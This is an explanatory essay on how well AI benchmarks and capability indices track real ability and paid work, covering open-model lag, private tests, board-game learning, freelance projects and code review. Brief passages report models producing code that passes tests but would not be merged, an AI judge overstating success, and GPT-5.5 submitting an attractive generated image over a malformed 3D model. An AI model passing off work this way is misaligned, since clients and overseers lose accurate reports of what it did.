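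Developers report some of the public benchmark scores themselves. About 70% of the GSM8K scores come from developers' technical reports, and every open model counted as the first to cross a threshold on Humanity's Last Exam has a self-reported score. If open developers used favourable settings or published only good results, the lag on public benchmarks would look too short even without any special training. Self-reported scores are most common in the data from 2023 and 2024, so they affect the early part of the trend more than the latest estimate.

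The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 made many of the decisions about which data to use. It judged whether the model recorded as first across each threshold had plausibly been first, since no benchmark tests every model. Ihle published Claude's reasons and overruled some decisions, always to keep data that Claude had rejected. The 110 data points cover 17 benchmarks, an average of only six or seven each, so different judgements could change the results noticeably.

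Open models also may not have run properly. Organisations with private tests often avoid sending their questions to Chinese developers and use other companies to host the models. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that when Epoch AI ran the open model GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 hosting services, its score ranged from about 80% to less than 40%. The causes included cut-off answers and incorrectly transmitted settings. Ihle, Epoch AI and METR try to choose reliable hosts, but small losses in score are hard to detect and would lengthen the lag on private tests most.

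### A government test on its own servers

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the hosting problem when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to check its setup. It also committed to its benchmarks in advance. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked only about two months behind. DeepSeek itself put the lag at 3 to 6 months, as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes.

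CAISI's private PortBench asks models to rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language. Its scores can be compared with those on public tests:

| Benchmark | Access | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Private | 41% | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Public | 73% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
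| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 87% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 90% | 97% | 92% | 100% |

The four models rank in the same order on PortBench and SWE-bench Verified, but DeepSeek's V4 is 34 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench and only 7 behind on SWE-bench Verified. PortBench seems to separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, whoever made them, since GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, falls just as far behind. The wider gap therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek tuned V4 to the public test.

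One way to allow for this is to place DeepSeek's score on a scale from GPT-5.4 mini's score (0%) to GPT-5.5's (100%). DeepSeek is at 8% on PortBench and 13% on SWE-bench Verified, a difference too small to be meaningful given the errors in the scores. On the other public tests, it is no higher than 0% in hacking (where CAISI estimated its score from a subset of tasks) and on FrontierScience, but reaches about 33% on GPQA Diamond and 70% in mathematics. In these data, DeepSeek's position depends more on the subject than on whether the questions are public. However, OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5.4 mini to public tests too, which would make it a poor baseline.

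### Whether hidden questions change the order

In July, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open model at the time of its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists scores for five models on both coding tests:

| Model | PortBench (private) | SWE-bench Verified (public) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.1% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 81.0% |
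| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.8% | 73.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 75.3% |

Eight of the ten pairs of models rank in the same order on both tests, and all three closed models score higher than both open ones on each test. The two open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, swap places, but their scores are too close to rank. Two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also swap places, and that change is too large to be noise.

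Claude's results also suggest that the gap between public and private gains isn't limited to open developers. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, Claude improved by about 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and by less than 1 point on PortBench. But Opus 4.8's PortBench score has a standard error of 4 points, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed.

Rankings change more when developers choose the tests. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench the model scored 18 points below the older Opus 4.6. Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot announced in July 2026, beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that 24 of these tested vision or agentic skills and that none was a serious mathematics benchmark. On FrontierMath, Kimi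 K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 lagged American models by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI.

Artificial Analysis has since moved towards private tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave hidden test sets more weight "to prevent gaming". In October it released a version in which 60% of the index comes from tests with private questions or hidden answers. It reported that the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. But the company also added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed three others, so harder tasks or a different mix of subjects could have widened the gap even if every question had been public.

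A wide gap in points can also reflect a short lag in time when the leading models are improving quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on 3 December.

The general factor depends more on the models' ranking than on the gaps between their scores, and CAISI's hidden coding test mostly changed the gaps.

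## Tests that people pass and models fail

The general factor summarises differences between models, so it can't reveal a weakness that all of them share. Suppose that three models and one person take a science test and a puzzle test:

| Test-taker | Science | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 20% |
| Model B | 60% | 30% |
| Model C | 80% | 40% |
| Person | 22% | 98% |

Across the three models in the table, the two tests correlate at exactly 1. The correlation would still be 1 if the models had no trouble with puzzles and each scored 40 points higher on them. Correlations depend only on how far each model's score is from the average, so lowering every model's score on a test by the same amount doesn't change any correlation, or any factor or component calculated from the correlations. Including the person lowers the correlation to −0.59.

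If every model scores zero on a test, that weakness also doesn't show up in the correlations. The scores have no variance, so the correlation formula divides by zero and the analyst has to drop the test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same limitation. It treats a benchmark on which all models share a weakness as a harder test, just as it treats one they have all practised equally as an easier test. Researchers need another kind of test-taker, such as people, to find out whether the benchmark is hard for everyone or only for AI models.

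Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who analysed the components of benchmark scores, proposed checking whether an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual correlates with the general factor. He saw two obstacles. Outsiders can't tell what counts as unusual because they don't know what the models were trained on. He also suspected that benchmarks attract more attention when the top models do badly on them. If so, the best-known tests of this kind will make models look less general than they are.

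Such a test can show whether models keep their usual order and whether they do as well on the new task as their other scores suggest. In the table, the models keep their order perfectly on the puzzles, but all do far worse than a person who knows much less science.

### Tests borrowed from neuropsychology

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, which found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in ten standard benchmarks, also used tests from outside the usual set. The researchers gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three tests adapted from ones that psychologists use on people:

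| Test | Task | People's average |
|---|---|---|
| Raven's Progressive Matrices | Find the pattern that completes a 3 × 3 grid | 81% with images, 43% with text |
| Spatial Working Memory | Find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already ruled out | 0.90 out of 1 |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting | Match cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning | 0.78 out of 1 |

The human samples were small. Eleven people took the box and card tests, and nine took each text version of the matrices. The 81% figure comes from an earlier study.

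The score on the box test is the share of tokens found, multiplied by one minus the ratio of avoidable errors to valid guesses. Someone who finds six of eight tokens and makes eight avoidable errors in 40 guesses gets 0.75 × 0.80, or 0.60. The models could see all their earlier moves, so they didn't have to remember them. People who could also see their earlier moves scored 0.98.

The best models matched or beat people on all three tests when the problems were presented as text. For example, Grok 4 Fast solved 69% of the multiple-choice text matrices, while people solved 43%. Most models did worse with images. On the image versions of the box test, models' scores ranged from 0 to 1, while people's scores clustered near the top. Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score on the easier image version and 0.79 on the harder one, where people averaged 0.88 and several models scored close to zero.

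The researchers conclude that in the box test, people struggle to remember what has happened, while models struggle to use information they already have. GPT-5's results suggest a simpler problem with reading the image. Its score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the image, although the text added no new information, so GPT-5 could evidently use the information once it didn't have to get it from a picture. The researchers found that the stronger models' errors were mostly failures to keep track of the boxes, such as reopening an empty one, but a model that misreads the picture could make the same mistake.

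The models ranked in largely the same order on the three tests as on eleven standard benchmarks. Their averages on the two sets correlated at 0.86, though with only ten models the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. But someone who knew only the standard scores would not have guessed that several models could hardly do the box test from a picture.

The image version of Raven's matrices was an exception. It correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. Across the six models that also had scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, the two tests correlated at 0.87. Both may measure a visual ability that the general factor misses. But the researchers turned off reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast on the matrices because both models used up their output limits, and this may have changed the ranking. If the 0.09 covers all ten models, its 95% interval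 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the matrices could still be fairly strongly linked to the general factor.

### People and models on one scale

The four-ability version of Epoch's index, mentioned earlier as possible evidence for more than one dimension, compares people and models across many more benchmarks. The policy lab that built it included nine groups of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. One number per test-taker could not describe them all, because most people score nearly 100% on ARC-AGI's puzzles and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite. When the lab fitted a single scale, it left out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

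In the larger version, each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty d, a score g that guessing would give, and four positive weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much it depends on each ability:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Because the formula adds the abilities together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The lab named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most and on the others least. This is how the best models compared with people at the end of August 2026:

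| Ability | Defining benchmarks | Best models |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (predicting physical events from pictures) | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP (knowledge relevant to weapons) | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | About level with a skilled generalist |
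| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests | Below people |

The last row means little, because nobody had run the benchmarks that define this ability most purely on models newer than mid-2024.

The best model scored 95% on GPQA Diamond, a science test. Experts in the relevant field scored 81%, and skilled people from outside it scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. On the chemistry part of WMDP, the best model scored 81% and experts 43%. The lab thinks these tests mostly reward broad recall and that a lead on them doesn't make models better scientists. Even so, models that beat every group of people at science did not beat most of them at abstract puzzles, according to this index, though their science scores might suggest they would.

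The index is less useful for checking whether models rank in the same order on every ability, because the lab fitted it on the assumption that each new release in a model family improves on the previous one unless the scores clearly show otherwise. This assumption pushes the estimates of all four abilities up together within a family.

The lab needed that assumption because its table was so sparse. Without it, repeated runs produced two different sets of abilities, even after the lab constrained the fit so that experts were at least as good as generalists at everything. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four abilities, but their estimates for people still differed. Six runs gave the results in the table. In the other four, average people were still ahead of the best models on fluid intelligence, and models were close to passing every human group on agentic tasks.

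Both groups of runs fitted the scores equally well. Their estimates of people's scientific ability were almost identical, so the models' lead there is fairly secure. How far models are behind on puzzles is much less certain. With three abilities instead of four, the runs still produced different sets of abilities, so the number four isn't a firm finding about AI models either.

### Learning an obscure board game

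Burnham later helped build a benchmark close to his proposed test. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which a model repeatedly plays the board game Earthborne Rangers. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. It consists almost entirely of cards and needs very little spatial reasoning, so weak vision can't be the main reason for a low score.

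Each playthrough covers five in-game days, takes an experienced person two to four hours, and has 21 objectives. The model gets the rulebook and can take notes. In the original version, it played 10 or 30 times, and only the last fifth of its playthroughs counted, so it could experiment in the others.

In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs. All three achieved far fewer objectives than an expert, who had achieved 20. Much of the problem was "fatigue", which removes cards from a player's deck and ends the day when none are left. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round this way, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and 3.5 for random play. A day therefore lasted about 15 rounds for the expert and fewer than eight for the two models. Models also tried few kinds of deck, although the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst.

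Even a strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more. Epoch AI concluded that models "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning the kinds of task they have practised. This fits Sutskever's criticism well, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were among the strongest models of the time on standard benchmarks, yet they learned nothing measurable from dozens of hours' worth of play.

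That result didn't last long. *Epoch AI's Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* separates learning from initial skill. A model plays ten times, and the better of its last two scores counts. In a separate run, it plays only twice and has to do its best immediately. Its learning score is the first result minus the second. At the end of July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, several frontier models gained two or three objectives from practice, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained five in one setting. More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

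The comparison with people comes from 13 players who used nearly the same interface as the models. Epoch AI couldn't make the players start again without any experience, so it compared their last two playthroughs with their first two. The players knew the first two didn't count, which may have exaggerated their improvement. The models could therefore be even closer to people than Ou's title suggests.

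Models' overall scores rose too, partly because GPT-6 Astra exploited one overpowered card. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts this way, according to Epoch AI's staff page for Benjamin Ou. The best human player had used the same card, so this was a legitimate discovery. But the card lets a player skip much of the planning that the benchmark is supposed to test, and Epoch AI has since banned it. The ban made no significant difference to several other strong models, which had never worked out how to exploit the card. Frontier models now score above the median person on average, and occasionally as high as the best person.

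### Whether game scores follow the index

Epoch AI plots each model's score on the game against its ECI, with a line showing the score the index predicts. A model above the line is better at the game than its general level implies. The plot can show whether models rank the same on the game as on the index, but not whether they are all worse at the game than they should be, because the models' own scores determine where the line goes. In July, models could have been close to the line even though all of them were far below the expert.

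The evidence is mixed on whether models rank in the same order on the game as on ECI. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, as their ECI scores would predict, but GPT-5.2 may have been about as good as GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra led on both measures when it came out. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports an ECI of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That lead of two to four points was little indication that Astra would jump to perfect scores on the game.

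Small changes in the setup can also change how models rank. When a model's working text gets too long, the software summarizes it. Summarizing earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 12, a change of between two and three objectives for each model. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, praised the game but thought the way it handled notes and summaries held models back, so some of the original failure may have come from the setup.

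### What a closed gap proves

The setup mattered even more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals players must discover by trying things out. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and up to 99.9% when it could also keep its reasoning from earlier steps. At a low reasoning setting, the same change raised its score from 17.5% to 98.0%.

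If every model takes a test under conditions that lower its score, the low scores can look like a weakness the models share. When Astra had access to its earlier reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected that people would still learn from fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games.

Astra also did well on Slay the Spire, a video game about building a deck of cards. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Astra won 98% of runs at that difficulty and 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%.

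One model did well on three games that had been hard for AI. The deep explanation easily accounts for this, since a rise in general ability should close several gaps between models and people at once. But a company could get the same result by training its model on many games. All three games are turn-based with fixed rules, and ARC Prize notes that its environments have closed-ended goals and lack the complexity of the real world. It considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not proof of general intelligence.

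Slay the Spire 2 came out in 2026, so models know less about it than about the original, but Astra still won 35% of runs at the hardest difficulty. That setting is easier than the original's hardest, and top players win about 95% of the time. Mantell and Stewart note that Astra's result suggests the scores on the original don't come only from knowing that game. Those scores could still come from practice on other deck-building games.

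The learning scores on EBR-bench are better evidence of general progress. Epoch AI calculates them by subtracting a model's score when it has only two playthroughs of the game from its score after ten. Training on similar card games should mostly improve a model's initial skill, which raises both scores by about the same amount and so has little effect on the difference. The rise in learning scores since July is therefore hard to explain by familiarity with card games alone, though familiarity could still help somewhat, because a player who understands such games may learn more from each attempt. Companies may also have trained models to keep better notes during long tasks, but that skill is less narrow than the ones Sutskever described because it would be useful in many kinds of work.

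When models begin to pass a test they used to fail, the general factor will usually appear to cover the new task, whatever the cause. Suppose ten models all fail a test, which excludes it from the analysis. The two models with the highest general scores then learn to pass it. If the ten general scores are evenly spaced, the test now correlates with them at 0.70, even if the two developers trained for that task and nothing else improved. The strongest models often come from the companies with the most money for training, so new tasks will tend to join the positive manifold in this way.

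## Whether benchmark scores predict results in real work

Board games and puzzles are still tests. Psychologists take intelligence tests seriously partly because the scores also predict results outside testing, such as job performance, which they call external validity. Epoch AI likens ECI to an IQ test, which raises the question of whether models with a higher index also do more useful work.

Even for people, researchers disagree about how strongly general mental ability predicts job performance. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put the correlation at 0.51. Sackett and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, put it at 0.31. These correlations correspond to about 26% and 10% of the variance in job performance.

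Much of the dispute is about an adjustment to the correlation between test scores and job performance. An employer can measure performance only for the people it hired, and if it hired those with high scores, their scores will vary less than the applicants' did. That weakens the correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that many of the studies had tested existing employees, for whom the usual adjustment was too large. In-Sue Oh and colleagues replied in 2023 that leaving out the adjustment can understate how well the tests predict performance.

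Studies of AI models tend to have the opposite problem, because their samples often run from feeble old models to the latest ones.

### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

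Ho and colleagues checked whether their capability estimates, which became the basis of ECI, predict these horizons. They fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. The estimates explained 85% of the variance. But the comparison covered only about 26 models, so the test used only about ten.

Most single benchmarks did worse. GPQA Diamond explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Six benchmarks beat the combined estimate, including FrontierMath at 97%, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data. SWE-bench Verified made predictions worse than guessing the average, even though it tests coding and METR's tasks are largely about software.

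The fitted line was

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability on the paper's original scale. The horizon doubles when C rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.19. GPT-5 is 0.84 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that scale and 20 points above it on ECI, so a doubling takes about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI rounded this to 5 points when it launched the index.

Epoch AI published tables of both measures in December 2025, and 26 models clearly match between them. Across all 26, ECI explains 89% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, and a doubling takes 4.8 points. Among the 16 models released in 2025, it explains only about 70%. (Epoch AI describes the benchmarks in its correlation analysis as inputs to ECI, and METR's is apparently one of them, so some of this agreement may be automatic.)

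| Model | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 19 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 39 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.4 | 2 hours 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |

ECI separates the models of 2023 from those of 2025 very well, but models with nearly the same index can have time horizons that differ by a factor of two or three. Aigazine's *Epoch Data Shows Gemini 3 Pro Leads with 4.9-Hour Time Horizon* reports that Epoch AI used ECI to predict a horizon of about 2.6 hours for Opus 4.5, just over half of what METR measured. The forecast falls within METR's wide interval of 1.8 to 20 hours, so it wasn't clearly wrong.

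Anthropic calculates a version of ECI that also includes its internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that this version explains more than 99% of the variance in log time horizons. The internal index probably covers only Anthropic's own models. If so, the close fit is less surprising, because a company's newer models usually beat its older ones at most things.

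Time horizons don't measure paid work either. Software grades METR's tasks, as it does in many benchmarks, and models do much worse on the messier tasks in the set. The link between time horizons and ECI is therefore mostly a link between different tests.

Epoch AI considers the April 2024 acceleration in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) consistent with a 40% acceleration in time horizons in October 2024. Lewis objects in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that both could come from the same measurement artefact, which would weaken the evidence that progress sped up.

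### Freelance projects

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) is much closer to paid work. It contains 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, with a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours. They include product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. The model gets the client's brief and files and works alone. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

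Nobody appears to have published a correlation between RLI and ECI, but six models from 2025 have scores on both:

| Model | ECI, December 2025 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 1.25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 2.50% |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 1.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 3.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.4 | 2.08% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.2 | 0.83% |

Across the six models, the rank correlation between ECI score and RLI automation rate is 0.14, which is close to zero. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest ECI score and the second-lowest automation rate. Both Claude models rank higher on RLI than on ECI, as one might expect from their relative strength at agentic tasks.

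These rates are too low to rank the models reliably. Opus 4.5's 3.75% is nine of 240 projects and Gemini 3 Pro's 1.25% is three, a gap that chance could produce fairly easily. The test conditions also changed. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first models had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed, while Opus 4.5 had more time and software. GPT-5.2's RLI result also comes from a lower reasoning setting than its score in the ECI table.

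By July 2026, models were no longer scoring near zero. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also has the highest ECI in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. Adding it to the six models above raises the rank correlation to 0.46, though the increase depends entirely on this one model.

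The best rate rose more than sixfold in less than a year, from 2.5% when RLI launched. Part of the rise comes from better conditions. The three new models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, to cover its higher prices.

Time horizons are a poor predictor of whether models can do this kind of work. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, models did no worse on the longer ones. A model that can finish hours' worth of digital art in minutes may fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly. So even if ECI perfectly predicted a model's time horizon, we still wouldn't know which of these projects the model could do.

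### Office tasks

Results on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, are very different. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take professionals seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best result in February 2026, winning or tying 74% of comparisons.

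The ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 71% at its highest reasoning setting, but only 2.5% on RLI at a medium setting. Both benchmarks use people to compare the model's work with a professional's, and both are meant to measure economically valuable work. Brand and Burnham attribute the gap to RLI's longer projects and to models' weakness with images, video and sound. That weakness seems more important, because models did no worse on RLI's longer projects. A buyer who had only GPT-5.2's ECI of 152 to go on could not have known which result to expect.

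The evidence on how models rank is better for office tasks. Zhu's study is the closest thing to a published test of a general index. Four of its 12 benchmarks resemble paid work: GDPval, a test of command-line tasks and two tests of customer service. Zhu predicted scores on each of these from a plain average of the other eleven benchmarks. The average explained 77% of the variance in scores among configurations held out of the fit, compared with 46% for release date and scale alone. Replacing the average with three factors raised the figure to 81%.

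That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88, far above the 0.31 or 0.51 for people, but the comparison unfairly favors AI. Employers observe job performance outside the test, whereas Zhu was predicting benchmarks from other benchmarks, and the eleven always included at least three of the work-like ones. The GDPval scores came from a version by the company Artificial Analysis in which an AI model judges the work instead of a human expert. Those scores are also ratings from contests between models, so they show which model does better work but not how much of it a customer would accept.

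In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) wrote a separate benchmark for each of 43 GDPval occupations and tested ten models on them. The models' ranking on an occupation's benchmark correlated at 0.67, on average, with their ranking on GDPval's tasks for that occupation. In most comparisons, these benchmarks predicted GDPval results at least as well as general-purpose benchmarks did. An advantage for occupation-specific benchmarks would suggest that general ability isn't all that matters, but the study tested only ten models and the advantage wasn't statistically significant in every comparison.

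### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems in open-source software, and automatic tests decide whether the fix works. In the actual projects, a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these two standards. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.)

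Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic tests, and about half of the changes that had passed the tests would not have been merged. These changes had poor style, ignored the project's conventions, broke other code, or failed to fix the original problem.

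Five models are too few for a useful correlation with ECI, and METR didn't calculate one. GPT-5 has the highest ECI of the five, but METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models. Scores also seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly under the maintainers' standard than on the automatic tests. That difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that were the best when released. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

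Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, and these tests may reject other valid solutions. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, so overly strict tests probably don't offset much of the gap.

### Ranking models and counting finished jobs

An index can rank models correctly and still be badly wrong about how much work they finish. The Center for AI Safety ran into this when it built an AI judge to replace RLI's human evaluators. It tuned the judge until its overall pass rate matched the human one for four earlier models, then tried it on two new ones:

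| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge's ranking of the models had a 0.90 correlation with the human ranking, but the judge overstated the new models' success by a factor of two to three. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was malformed, and the attractive picture came from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this. The Center for AI Safety thinks AI judges fail to do so because they are as weak at using such software as the models they grade.

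A simple calculation shows how a ranking can survive while the amounts change completely. Suppose a job has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the client rejects the work if any step is wrong. If mistakes are independent, the share of jobs the model finishes is

pⁿ

If a job has 20 steps and every step must be right, a model that gets 90% of steps right finishes 12% of jobs, and one that gets 95% right finishes 36%. A benchmark of single steps would rank the two models correctly but make both look nearly ready to take over the work. It would also make the better model's lead look small, although that model finishes three times as many jobs.

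Low automation rates don't prove that a model lacks most of the necessary skills, because a few weak steps are enough to spoil a project. Automation rates could also rise quickly once those steps improve, as they did on RLI between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

### What the gap could mean

One can make a good case from these results that models' skills are narrow, as Sutskever suspects. Reinforcement learning with automatic graders rewards code that passes tests, and models learned to write such code, but maintainers often reject it. GPT-5.2 did well on GDPval's self-contained documents and failed nearly every RLI project. Scale AI found that almost half of the failed projects in its early analysis involved amateurish work and more than a third were incomplete, faults a freelancer would have noticed before sending the work to a client.

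The evidence for the opposite view is that models have improved at a wide range of work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found steady gains across many kinds of task and little sign of sudden jumps in a few. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that take people about an hour and a half, and by 2025 they succeeded at more than 70%. Scores on RLI also rose, and its projects are hard to train on because all but ten are private. But developers would also produce broad gains if they trained models for many kinds of work at once.

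Much of the gap may be unrelated to how general a model's ability is. The models METR tested had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models can't meet the maintainers' standard. That standard was also strict, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes.

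The effect of missing context is harder to study because GDPval and RLI both supply everything a task needs and leave out a company's policies, half-finished files and changing priorities. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but mainly for isolated tasks that a person delegates and checks. A very capable model could still do poorly in a job where nobody has told it what a colleague would know.

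Slow adoption could explain why the economic effects lag behind the scores even where models do the work well. Wan and colleagues estimated that AI could save workers at least a quarter of their time on 7,159 tasks, and found little or no use of Claude for 79% of them. Apart from the need for physical work, the main obstacles they identified were privacy and chatbots' lack of access to companies' own software systems. But their estimates came from a language model playing the part of a worker, so some of the time savings may not be real. Employees may also have tried AI on some of these tasks and given up.

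Productivity trials avoid some of these problems because they measure what happens when people use AI in their own jobs. METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers and AI tools from early 2025. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although the best models then could solve 40% to 52% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified. METR now considers the slowdown slightly less surprising, since maintainers would have rejected many of those solutions. Other trials have found clear gains in productivity, as Wan and colleagues note. The early-2025 tools are also far behind those of late 2026.

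Such trials can't yet show whether ECI predicts productivity. A typical trial compares people who have an AI tool with people who don't, which gives one result for one generation of models, and trials differ too much in their workers and tasks for their results to be compared across ECI scores. A direct test would randomly assign models with different ECI scores to people in the same job and measure how much acceptable work they finish. Repeating it in several occupations would give something like the correlation between people's test scores and job performance, which psychologists have debated for decades.
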